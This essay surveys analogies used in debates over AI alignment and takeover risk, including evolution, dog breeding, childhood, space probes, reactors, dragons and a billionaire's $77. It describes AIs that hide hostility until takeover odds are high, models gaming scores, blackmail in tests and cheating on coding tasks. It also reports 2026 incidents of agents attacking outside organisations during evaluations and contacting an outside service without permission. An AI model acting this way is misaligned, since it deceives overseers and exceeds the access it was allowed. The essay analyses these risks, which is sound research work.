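Dogs show some of what breeding can do. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. They also respond strongly to human faces with oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many breeds rarely attack people unprompted, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people deliberately bred to be aggressive. One writer who prefers this comparison argues that it makes no sense to judge dogs by whether they want to spread their genes, since their breeders wanted them to behave well around people. But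 the writer is unsure whether a superintelligent dog would be safe, because it might replace us with ideal owners who loved it and played with it more than any human does.

A breeder can also test what a dog has learned. A shepherd who wants a dog that leaves the lambs alone even when no one is watching can hide and see what it does. Developers can likewise train an AI on cases in which the intended goal and a likely substitute call for different actions. The developer of the mail filter did this by adding one infected message from a known sender. Human evolution involved no such planning, so no one arranged cases that separated sweetness from calories to prepare people for sucralose.

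### Orange tigers and wheezing pugs

Sabien answered the breeding argument with the example of tigers. Their bright orange coats stand out to people in a green forest but camouflage them well from deer, which can't easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for their prey to see, but it put no pressure on how they looked to anyone else. Sabien expects that AI developers will likewise get results on the traits they know to select for, while other traits change in ways they don't notice.

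As he acknowledged, this is a case of natural selection, but it still applies to breeding because breeders can't deliberately select for traits they don't know about. It doesn't show that the unnoticed traits will be arbitrary, though. Mammals' hair has pigments that make it black, brown, red or yellow, but not green, so orange was the available color that a deer would take for green. Someone who knew about the pigments could have predicted the orange coat, so the argument again depends on inductive bias. The coat also did tigers little harm until they met hunters who could tell orange from green.

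In Sabien's other example, which is real, people bred pugs and bulldogs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. He took this to show that breeding goes wrong even when people start with a familiar animal and know what they want. But the wheezing is easy to hear, and breeders kept producing these dogs because buyers liked the face. So the example is better evidence that people tolerate faults they know about than that they can't detect faults. This is a worry about AI too, since a company may be slow to fix a fault that its customers enjoy.

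Sabien's remaining objection was that a dog breeder starts with an animal whose basic nature is known and can change it only so much, while a neural network could turn into many more kinds of thing. Davis thought developers still had the advantage, because they can specify billions of inputs and the output they want for each. For contrast, he asked Sabien to imagine breeding a dog to speak perfect English.

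### Learning within one lifetime

Breeders change a dog's brain only through its genes, but learning changes the brain directly. Quintin Pope, who co-wrote the parody of counting arguments, therefore thinks that human learning is much more informative than evolution about how an AI's values will generalize, though still not very informative.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also objected to the last row of the mapping. The book's argument treats modern people as a system that trained in one environment and then behaved differently in another. But nobody alive today learned anything in the ancestral environment. A modern child's brain learns from birth in a world that already has ice cream. Pope describes ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs, like two fresh copies of a system trained on different data. The fact that they behave differently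 tells us little about how either would handle inputs unlike its own training data.

This fits the ice cream example well. People who crave ice cream have usually eaten it, and their brains rewarded them for it. An ancient hunter placed in a supermarket would be more like a finished AI in a new setting, although he would keep learning there.

A defender of the evolution analogy can reply that the table pairs the network's parameters with the genome, which changed little between the savanna and the supermarket. What people learn during their lifetime would then correspond to what a finished AI learns while people are using it. Buckman proposes this mapping in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. He pairs gradient descent with human evolution, and human learning with *in-context learning*, in which a model learns from the text it is given while its parameters stay the same.

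Pope and Buckman disagree about the mapping, and facts about AI can help decide between them. Pope's version fits better if a system gets nearly all its habits from training, and Buckman's fits better if it acquires important habits and aims while it works.

Barnett and colleagues prefer the comparison with learning because natural selection can influence behavior only indirectly. It adjusts the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. They compare selection to training a program that then trains a neural network. Someone who knows only what the outer program was optimized for will have trouble predicting the network's quirks, but that difficulty is little evidence of how well one can predict a network from the data used to train it directly. In their view, you do get what you train for. For example, a child who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks it is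 wrong to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

The comparison with childhood can just as easily support the opposite conclusion. Sabien's essay compares developers' tests to the rules that parents, schools and churches impose in the hope of teaching empathy or piety. Many children learn to look obedient, then leave home and show quite different values. Sabien warns readers not to conclude that AIs are conscious or are deceiving anyone. Even usury is a mixed example, because medieval Christians learned that it was a sin, yet merchants found ways to charge for loans under other names.

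Parents are also worse placed than developers in one respect, because they can't choose what their children enjoy. A child can enjoy humiliating someone or getting away with a lie, so parents sometimes have to work against rewards that the child's own brain supplies. Developers decide what to reward in training. In principle they could reward better behavior than any parent could hope for, but they may also reward the wrong things, such as flattery, because users like it.

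### What each comparison keeps

Four features of AI training have come up as reasons to prefer one comparison to another. All of them are candidates for deciding features:

| Feature of AI training | Natural selection | Dog breeding | Childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone chooses the objective | No | Yes | Partly, through upbringing |
| Each step adjusts the network itself | No, it changes the mix of genes | No, it changes the mix of genes | Yes, roughly |
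| Someone controls the reward | No | Partly: the breeder decides which dogs have puppies, but not what a puppy enjoys | Partly: parents can praise and punish, but genes fix much of what feels good |
| The trained system itself enters the new environment | The genome does, but each brain starts afresh | The genome does, but each brain starts afresh | Yes, but the person keeps learning |

None of the three comparisons matches AI training in every row. Breeding is the best for examining the effect of someone choosing the objective, and childhood is the best for examining the effect of direct adjustment. An argument that depends on both features can't rely on either comparison alone.

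All three also leave out that a language model gets most of its knowledge by predicting enormous amounts of text that people wrote. Pope thinks this is a reason for hope. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he argued that evolution could not make our ancestors value genetic fitness directly because they had no concept of it, whereas human values appear throughout the training data of current AI systems.

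Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this kind of hope in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on their book's website. They compare a language model to someone shut in a box who spends trillions of hours learning to predict conversations between aliens. That person doesn't have to get drunk to predict what a drunk alien will say, or become friendly to imitate a friendly one. This is correct but limited. An AI must have some grasp of a value before it can aim at it, but it could understand a value without holding it, as many swindlers understand honesty. None of the three comparisons shows whether training also makes an AI care about the values it understands.

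### Which way does fine control cut?

The size of the human genome shows how coarse selection on genes is. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome comes to about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky and Soares give the same figure and add that much of the genome is repetitive. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, more than a thousand times the size of the genome.

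There is a similar gap in the number of steps. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One brain therefore makes more than 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes a single step.

Both sides accept that the difference between evolution and AI training is huge, but they draw opposite conclusions. Barnett and colleagues think directly adjusting the whole network ties its behavior closely to the training data and makes it much more predictable. Yudkowsky and Soares think the coarseness of evolution is part of the reason people are capable of real friendship.

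Their explanation is that our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends. A small genome can't hold a complete guide to faking friendship, and people had to seem honest long before they were smart enough to know when they could safely lie, so genes that made them actually care about their friends were a simple solution. Gradient descent can fit a vast number of separate conversational patterns into a model and favors simple solutions less strongly, so it is under less pressure to produce an AI that cares. They add that most evolved animals didn't end up like us either. Lions, for instance, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

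More control over the network lets developers fit the behavior they want more exactly, but different motives can produce the same behavior, so the critics' best-known disanalogy does not automatically support their side. It matters whether training tends to produce many narrow habits or a few broad dispositions. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, training on insecure code also changed the models' answers on unrelated subjects, which counts against the idea that gradient descent only stores separate patterns.

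On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against saying that early language models were at the lizard or insect stage, because gradient descent is so different from natural selection. A critic could fairly ask why that difference doesn't undermine their own fourth chapter too. The best answer is that the chapter relies on a much weaker similarity. Placing a model on a ladder of animals assumes that the two processes go through similar stages, while the chapter assumes only that both reward behavior without determining motives. That defense supports the claim that an AI could end up with the wrong motives, but it doesn't justify the phrase "vanishingly unlikely".

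### One leap in human history

People also cite evolution as evidence for a *sharp left turn*, a sudden leap in an AI's abilities that leaves it no longer aligned. Humans had little more than stone tools and fire for hundreds of thousands of years, then developed industry and computers in a very short time by evolutionary standards. By this argument, something inside an AI could likewise start to improve much faster than training can improve it.

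Pope answers that the human leap came from a particular cause, culture, which let people pass on some of what they learned. Before that, nearly everything an animal learned died with it, so billions of steps of learning were lost in each generation. He calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

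He doesn't think AI developers have any comparable waste to eliminate. They use most of their computing power to train one large model rather than millions of small learners that they soon delete. Researchers have tried two-level training, in which an outer process shapes an inner one that also learns. In one method, the inner level used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer level, far less than a billion times. Later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner computation.

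Pope illustrates this with a car company run by insane space clowns, which fits its cars with landmines instead of hubcaps. Some of the cars explode, but other carmakers can learn nothing from this except not to do the same. He concludes that once we understand why humans leapt ahead, and see that the cause is absent from AI development, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting the speed of AI progress.

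Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought this went too far. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he said that the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since the mechanism is rarely the same. Pope replied in a comment that Mowshowitz had misread him. Pope said he had meant to reject only two things: using the human leap as evidence for an AI leap, and attempts to defend evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI.

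Pope is persuasive about the particular mechanism, but he doesn't rule out a leap from some other cause. He says progress could become very fast if AIs do AI research or collect their own training data. Developers can study both in present systems, which he considers a better basis for forecasts than human prehistory.

### Possible or likely

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that when a process selects things for meeting some criterion, those things can end up with goals other than meeting it. Human evolution seems to be an example. But the essay argues that evolution gives almost no support for the stronger conclusion that an AI's goals will probably differ from the ones its developers trained for.

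The essay argues that evolution faced an impossible task. Genes influence how a brain develops, but the brain then learns from its surroundings, so no genome could ensure that every adult, in every environment, would want something as abstract as genetic fitness. Evolution's failure to produce such people is therefore weak evidence about training, which adjusts the network itself. The essay adds that evolution would be relevant if developers tried to set an AI's values by choosing only its architecture and a few training settings, which nobody does.

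A reader of the essay defended the argument without relying on evolution, treating it as just the best-known example of the point in Sabien's drawing, that good scores don't show how a system will behave elsewhere. This version seems the most defensible, but its conclusion is only that we don't know what the system will do. Getting from there to "vanishingly unlikely" requires either a claim about which motives training favors or a sound counting argument, and evolution provides neither.

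The same complaint appears in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between two characters, the worried Doomimir and the more hopeful Simplicia. Simplicia asks why anyone would declare the whole problem intractable because of an analogy with evolution, when the details of how AI works ought to matter.

### Predictions that could have failed

A comparison deserves some trust if people have used it to make predictions that could have turned out wrong. By that standard, the comparison with the brain has the best record in AI generally. Studies of animal vision inspired convolutional networks, which became a standard tool for recognizing images, and *experience replay*, in which a system learns again from stored episodes, resembles findings about the hippocampus. These successes concern how to build systems that learn well, so they don't show that an AI will absorb its trainers' values as a child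 might.

Defenders of the evolution analogy also list parallels between species and neural networks. Species that adapt to one niche do badly outside it, much as networks can fit their training data too closely, and both can lose old abilities under new pressures. But researchers already knew these facts about networks when the defenders made the list, and a flexible comparison can fit many known facts. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise use the difference between evolution and gradient descent to explain why the language models of 2024 seemed shallow to them. They call this a wild guess, and in August 2025 they wrote that newer models already seemed less shallow.

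Barnett and colleagues make a harsher charge, that the book's theory explains data after the fact but never makes a clear prediction. They wrote in November 2025 that millions of people use AIs every day in situations the training data never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. The book argues that friendly behavior is weak evidence, because developers trained the models until they behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could also dismiss the friendliness of a coworker who brings cookies to the office, since the cookies might be poisoned.

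The coworker isn't a very good parallel, because nobody adjusted the coworker's brain to produce the cookies. Developers do train AIs to seem friendly, so we would expect AIs to seem friendly whether or not they really are. Bad behavior that persists despite training tells us more. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds, including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and say that a theory of alien drives predicts such behavior. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are familiar human behaviors. The list can't settle whether AIs have alien drives, because neither side had said beforehand which misbehavior would count as alien and which as human.

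Christiano suspected that if Yudkowsky had made concrete predictions over the previous ten years, he would have lost many bets to people like Christiano, but nobody made those bets, so this is only a guess. Christiano's own claim about breeding is also hard to test, because he thought the breakdown would probably come far above human ability.

Pope listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and said he expected no catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance. Anyone can check this now by picking one from each list and seeing whether the technique still works after the advance. That would test his view of how alignment holds up as AI improves, although only for the kind of systems available at the time.

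Developers could test the breeding comparison with a similar experiment. They could train a model on cases where the intended goal and a substitute call for different behavior, see how it behaves on new kinds of cases, and repeat this with more capable models. If Christiano is right, the training should keep working as the models improve, at least for a long while. The comparison with natural selection leads to no clear prediction, because in evolution nobody was choosing the cases.

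## Space probes, dragons and aircraft: is there only one try?

A breeder who gets a vicious litter can choose different parents next time. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers will eventually lose that second chance. Their book divides AI development into the time before an AI can overpower people and the time after. They argue that developers can survive and correct a mistake before that point, but that afterwards an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed, leaving nobody to try again. Developers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work the first time they are needed after it. Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

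Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers can learn a lot from weak AIs. But they expect many critical differences between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones too strong to stop, and developers would have to allow for all of those differences in advance. Their claim that there is only one try doesn't require a sudden change. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, on the book's website, they say that they predict "endpoints, not pathways" and that progress might stall for years. The claim doesn't require perfection either, since they accept in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* that people who knew what they were doing could build an AI with some tolerance for error.

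A powerful AI has an option that a weak one lacks. The book's online supplement to chapter 10, quoted by a commenter on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), illustrates this with a coworker called Bob. Suppose you want to make Bob the dictator of your country, and you first test him by making him mock dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so the test is poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

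### A probe, a reactor and a rocket

The tenth chapter compares alignment to building a space probe. Engineers can shake a probe, freeze it and put it in a vacuum chamber, but they can't fly it to Mars first to see what goes wrong. In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software gave the thrusters' impulse in pound-force seconds and another team's expected newton seconds. In this comparison, the launch stands for the moment when an AI becomes able to overpower people, and the ground tests stand for everything developers do before that.

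Engineers can repair many faults after launch. When the main antenna of the Galileo probe failed to open on the way to Jupiter, they reprogrammed the probe to send its data through a smaller one. An AI that resisted correction would be harder to repair than a probe, which can't resist. But the comparison also leaves out a reason why probes are much less frightening, which is that even when a probe is lost, the people who built it survive and can launch another. After losing the Mars Climate Orbiter, NASA put another spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 2001.

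According to S.K., who annotated the Mechanize essay, the book's tenth and eleventh chapters also compare AIs with nuclear reactors whose behavior was hard to understand at the time. In a reactor, a gradual change can have a sudden effect. Each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions. If each fission causes slightly fewer than one more on average, the reaction dies away, and if it causes slightly more than one, the reaction grows. Less than 1% of the neutrons come out seconds late, and this delay normally gives operators time to adjust the reactor. Once the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, the reactor's power can multiply in a fraction of a second, as it did at Chernobyl in 1986.

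A commenter on the review used the same mathematics to explain how an AI's power could rise smoothly and still end in one decisive moment. The mathematics shows that such a threshold is possible. Physicists know that reactors have a threshold because they can calculate it, but nobody can do that for AI.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, complained in his review that the book describes accidents with reactors and spacecraft but none of the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that came home. He allowed that leaving out the successes would make sense if there really were a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. So the accidents can't establish that the threshold exists, because readers have to accept it before they can treat the successes as irrelevant.

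Yudkowsky's earlier dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) instead uses spaceflight to defend the abstract research that MIRI was doing at the time. Its characters want to reach the moon but live in a world that hasn't discovered the mathematics of orbits. One of them is working out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles an idealized Earth forever. When a skeptical friend asks what this has to do with the moon, she explains that nobody yet knows which way to point a rocket, and that the cannonball is a simpler case of the same confusion. The dialogue gives no reason to think there is only one try, since people who miss the moon can build another rocket, but it does suggest that they may keep missing if they don't understand why they missed.

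Some comparisons add the missing feature by assumption. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* imagines an inventor who can learn from earlier steam pumps but dies if the first engine is wrong, and who has never heard of brakes. The essay admits it has no explanation for why the inventor would die and asks readers to assume it for the sake of the analogy.

### Dragons that wait

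Yudkowsky and Soares also use a hypothetical case to argue that slow progress wouldn't help. They say that if you tried to enslave unfriendly dragons, it would hardly matter whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because once grown they would "look at each other and nod and then roast you". In Yudkowsky's description of the AI version, the AI hides all hostility while its chance of winning rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9999%.

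Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. The objection is weak because an imaginary case can still show that one thing doesn't follow from another. If dragons hate their keepers and can wait, raising them slowly won't be enough to save the keepers.

The story makes the dragons unfriendly from the start, which rules out the possibility that twenty years of living with small dragons could teach people to raise friendly ones. It therefore can't help anyone find out whether developers will learn to align AIs while the AIs are still weak.

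Barnett and colleagues' other objection is better. They say that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and that OpenAI achieved this by releasing models, seeing what went wrong and fixing it, without any single solution to alignment. Some of the improvement comes from greater ability, since GPT-1 was too weak to follow most instructions whatever its tendencies. But developers still corrected mistakes as they went, which the dragon story does not allow for.

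### Aircraft, Microsoft and enhanced people

The same essay offers three comparisons of its own. In the first, cars and aircraft became safe because engineers built successive versions, tested them in the real world and fixed what failed. For example, two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners in commercial service, broke up in the air in 1954. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water, raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin thousands of times, and found that the metal cracked from fatigue. Later designers knew to guard against such fatigue.

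But the Comet's makers had tested its cabin before it carried passengers, and the tests missed the danger. Aviation became safe even though early tests miss some faults, because a crash that kills everyone on board still leaves investigators alive to find the cause. People disagree about whether an AI disaster would leave anyone alive to do the same.

The second comparison is with Microsoft, which nobody could switch off like a tool but which couldn't easily take over the world. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, in which they can resist control only in some circumstances and people can notice and correct problems. However, Microsoft consists of people who live under the law, can talk to regulators and would die with everyone else in a catastrophe. It has also never left the middle range, so we can't learn from its record how something behaves when it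 does.

In the third comparison, people use genetic engineering to make their descendants smarter, and after many generations the enhanced people could easily defeat everyone else. Barnett and colleagues think it would be wrong to say there was only one try at making this safe, since many intermediate generations would have revealed problems in time. S.K. answers that enhanced people would keep most human instincts and would have to cooperate, because one of them alone could not rebuild civilization after killing everyone. Human generations are also long. Even on the essay's account, the unenhanced would eventually depend on the goodwill of people who could defeat them, though they would have had a century or more to encourage it.

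Barak reworked the example of Bob along similar lines. In his version there are many Bobs, and they already have jobs. They start as interns, become managers, then run a real town and later a province. He finds it highly unlikely that all of them would seem perfectly helpful until they ran the world, especially since they would have to hide their intentions flawlessly while still failing at other tasks. If things go badly, he expects the harm to grow gradually, so that people would have had "many shots and missed them all".

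Others prefer gradual exposure for similar reasons. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that if weak models spread early, people can build up their defenses as the models improve. He says preventing every small failure could leave society with no "immune system" when a large one comes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve.

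### What each comparison decides in advance

Three deciding features separate these cases, and a person who picks a case has usually settled all three without arguing for them.

| Source case | Does power grow gradually? | Do early failures resemble late ones? | Can people survive a failure and correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space probe | No, one launch changes everything | Only partly | Yes, though they lose the probe |
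| Nuclear reactor | Yes, up to a threshold | Only partly | Yes, though many may die |
| Unfriendly dragons | Yes | No, young dragons wait | No |
| Aircraft | Yes, from one model to the next | Mostly | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Nobody knows | Yes, so far |
| Enhanced people | Yes, over generations | Assumed | Yes, until the last generations |

Of the three cases that people use as warnings, the only one in which nobody survives a failure is imaginary. Humanity has no earlier example of a failure that killed everyone, because nobody would have been left to record it. This doesn't make the one-try claim false, but it means the last column has to be filled in with an argument about what a superintelligence could do rather than a story about engineering.

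The first column matters less than the critics suggest, because Yudkowsky and Soares accept that power may grow gradually. Most of the remaining dispute is about the middle column.

### Does success with weak systems carry over?

If a team has only played practice matches, its record is incomplete evidence of how it will do in the final. A commenter raised this concern with Barak, asking whether he meant that good results on problems A, B and C would carry over to a separate problem D, an AI that could take over. Barak replied that developers face a long series of problems, each slightly harder than the last, rather than one decisive test, and that they only have to get from the first *n* problems to the next one.

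Another commenter granted that the situation in which mistakes kill you differs from the one in which they don't, but pointed out that a difference need not matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Showing that alignment would fail in the move from one situation to the other takes a more specific argument.

One commenter used invented numbers to show how an AI's power could grow smoothly while its behavior changes suddenly. In the example, the AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it tries only once it believes the chance is 23%. It behaves perfectly for 22 days and then attacks. If the developers can make it overestimate its chances by 5 points, it attacks on day 18, and they learn that it is dangerous, provided they survive the 18% risk of a takeover. If it waits for 99%, the same trick exposes it only when its real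 chance is 94%.

Barak objected that this AI seems to care only about taking over. He also doubted that a single AI would make the decision. Many copies would be running, and several companies would have models of similar ability, so some would probably give themselves away. This point seems strong for different companies' models, but copies of one model may all make the same choice.

A more pessimistic version doesn't need exact thresholds. In it, AIs below a certain level of ability hide their intentions badly, so researchers can catch and study them. AIs above that level hide their intentions reliably, but they can't take over until they are much more capable. Researchers then have to learn everything from the AIs they can catch and apply it to AIs that hide reliably.

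So the reply that success with weak systems has no bearing on the critical step is too strong, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't need it. Weak systems can reveal some of the faults that would matter later, and the important question is what share they reveal.

### Twenty ways to fail

A toy model shows how much depends on that share. Suppose an AI project has 20 possible faults, any of which would be fatal once the AI is powerful. Each fault has probability t of being visible early, while people can still correct it. If a fault is visible early, developers fix it with probability 0.99. The faults are independent.

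The chance of handling one fault is 0.99t, so the chance of handling all 20 is (0.99t)²⁰.

| t, the chance that a fault is visible early | Chance that developers handle all 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 0.99 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 1.3 million |

Someone who thinks of aircraft assumes a high t. They may also assume that a missed fault will become visible after it kills a planeload of people, which pushes t close to 1. Someone who thinks of a probe assumes a low t, because some faults appear only in flight. Two people could agree that 90% of faults show up early and still react quite differently, because 90% sounds reassuring but leads to failure nine times out of ten.

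The model exaggerates the risk by treating every fault as fatal, and its figure of 20 faults is arbitrary. With 5 faults and t = 0.9, the chance of success is 56%.

Independence is also unrealistic, because faults can share a cause. An AI that hides its intentions might hide many faults at once, while an honest one might reveal them all. Suppose there is a 90% chance that all 20 faults are visible and a 10% chance that none are. Each fault still has a 90% chance of being visible, but the chance of handling all of them rises from 10% to 0.9 × 0.99²⁰, or 74%. Clustering helps here because the faults are all hidden in the same 10% of cases. But the model ignores repairs that create new faults or teach an AI to conceal old ones, and it keeps t fixed, although t could fall as AIs get better at hiding faults.

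The 0.99 is a guess too. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a warning is useless to people who don't know what to do about it. Their example is *Titan*, the submersible that Stockton Rush's company used to take customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. It imploded in 2023, killing Rush and four others. A low chance of repair could come either from a field having no remedy or from a person ignoring warnings. *Titan* fits the second better, because engineers outside the company had warned Rush about its design and knew how to build safer hulls.

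### Break-ins and pauses in 2026

According to a review in Lawfare, one question the book does not settle is what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Events in 2026 have partly answered it.

From July 11 to 13, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents were supposed to be taking part in an isolated cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In August, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent investigation. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored.

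OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, until August 28, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured evaluations, some of them as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

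Another incident followed at OpenAI on September 20, when an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot without permission, according to the Press Trust of India's account of a company report. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

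People who trust repeated correction can read this as roughly what Barak predicted in 2025. Serious failures appeared while they were still survivable, outsiders investigated, and companies paused to make changes. The pauses are also some evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's warning in *Will there be warning shots?* that each escape attempt would seem like old news by the time a slightly better one came along.

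The same events are much less comforting to people who expect one try. OpenAI found out about the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had disclosed it, and some of Anthropic's breaches had gone undisclosed for months. One of Barak's critics had asked companies to reach near-zero failure on safety-related tasks within their models' abilities before going any further, and they haven't done so. All of these agents were also too weak to take over the world, so their failures belong to the "before" period.

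The incidents are good evidence that t is well above zero for AIs that misbehave openly in pursuit of a score, but they can't show that it is 0.99. Calculating t requires dividing the number of faults people have seen by the total number, which nobody knows. Researchers could get a rough estimate by planting faults in models and counting how many a team finds without being told what they are, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

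They are more informative about repair. OpenAI let its large run go ahead on August 28 and had to stop a training run on September 20. The cause might have been a new fault or an old one that the company had seen and failed to fix. If it was an old one, the toy model's 0.99 for repair is too high. Lowering it to 0.9 while leaving t at 0.99 cuts the chance of success from 67% to 10%, just as lowering t did.

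## The billionaire and the 77 dollars: would a superintelligence spare the Earth?

Some people think humanity would survive even if developers missed a fault and a superintelligence with no interest in people escaped their control. They argue that the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so the AI could leave it to us and still take nearly all the energy and raw materials. This argument is common among *effective accelerationists*, who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

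In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky answers this question with the example of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. He imagines a superintelligence building a *Dyson shell*, a layer of solar collectors around the Sun that captures all its light. To keep us alive, the AI would have to leave a hole for the light that reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Arnault, who had about $170 billion, for $77.18, which he could easily afford but would refuse to give.

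The figure comes from geometry. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disk of radius r = 6.4 million meters at a distance d = 150 billion meters. At that distance the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², and the disk covers πr² of it. The Earth's share is therefore r²/4d², or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of $170 billion is about $77.

### What the refusal shows

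In a follow-up, Yudkowsky called this a "narrow analogy", meant only to show that a powerful mind won't give up even a small fraction of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one, but his fortune alone doesn't make it likely that he will spend $77 on any particular thing. Even if he spent all his money on random things at $77 each, he could buy only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

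Yudkowsky added that an AI that did care about us wouldn't need a large solar system to keep us alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

The analogy works as an answer to the accelerationists. They rely on the size of the solar system, but a sacrifice isn't worth making just because it is small. A shell with a hole collects slightly less energy than one without, so an AI that gets nothing in return has no reason to leave the hole.

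### Would it want all the light?

The comparison assumes that the AI has a use for every bit of sunlight. Yudkowsky's simplest reason for expecting this is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He also points to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without feeling any ambition. He says a version that gave pawns away once a win was certain would be more complicated to build.

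Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay replied that some game-playing programs ease off without anyone designing them to. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo tries to win, but doesn't try to win by a large margin. One commenter described games in which it led by 1.5 or 2.5 points with 20 moves left, then played carelessly and won by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Go programs that aim for the largest margin reportedly play much more aggressively.

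So an AI might leave some sunlight unused if it could fully meet its goals without it. Yudkowsky expects at least one of an AI's many goals to be open-ended, and thinks even a lazy AI might build a hardworking one to serve it. If there are several superintelligences, just one with an open-ended goal would be enough to take all the sunlight. The worry seems reasonable, but Arnault's refusal isn't evidence for it.

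### An Oreo for 77 dollars

People might hope to trade with a superintelligence for their sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault badly wanted a cookie, he could buy one for less elsewhere.

Ricardo's law of comparative advantage is a more serious argument for trade. It shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries still end up with 30 of each, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

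But the law compares trading with not trading and assumes that both countries go on existing, so it doesn't show that Freedonia gains more by trading than by seizing Sylvania's land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay, and some were slaughtered for glue. In the same way, a superintelligence would profit from leaving us our sunlight only if we could use that light to produce more of what it wants than it could produce itself.

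One commenter objected that using force has drawbacks. People fight back, and other AIs may stop trusting an AI that takes things by force. Even if these drawbacks were small, they could outweigh what the AI would gain by killing us. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, for example, but it wouldn't necessarily be better off. Yudkowsky argues that losing little by sparing people doesn't give an AI a reason to spare them, and the objection applies the same principle to killing them.

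Others answered that an AI with advanced enough nanotechnology could kill everyone while giving up almost nothing. The extra energy would also let it reach more distant stars before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range. The answer depends on how far ahead of everyone else the AI is when it acts, and the Oreo analogy gives no information about that.

An AI might also spare us to protect its reputation. One commenter suggested that it could someday meet another superintelligence, which would judge it by how it had treated its makers. It might keep us as a person might pay a dollar a year to store an inherited work of art in case a buyer turns up. Another commenter called this Pascal's wager and replied that such a meeting must also be likely enough to justify the trouble.

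### Arnault does give money away

A commenter called Zack pointed out that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who guessed that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another commenter put the total at around $100 million, which is about 1.3 million times $77. Zack's objection was only that the example didn't illustrate the point it was meant to. He did not conclude that superintelligences would be generous too, since they are nothing like Arnault.

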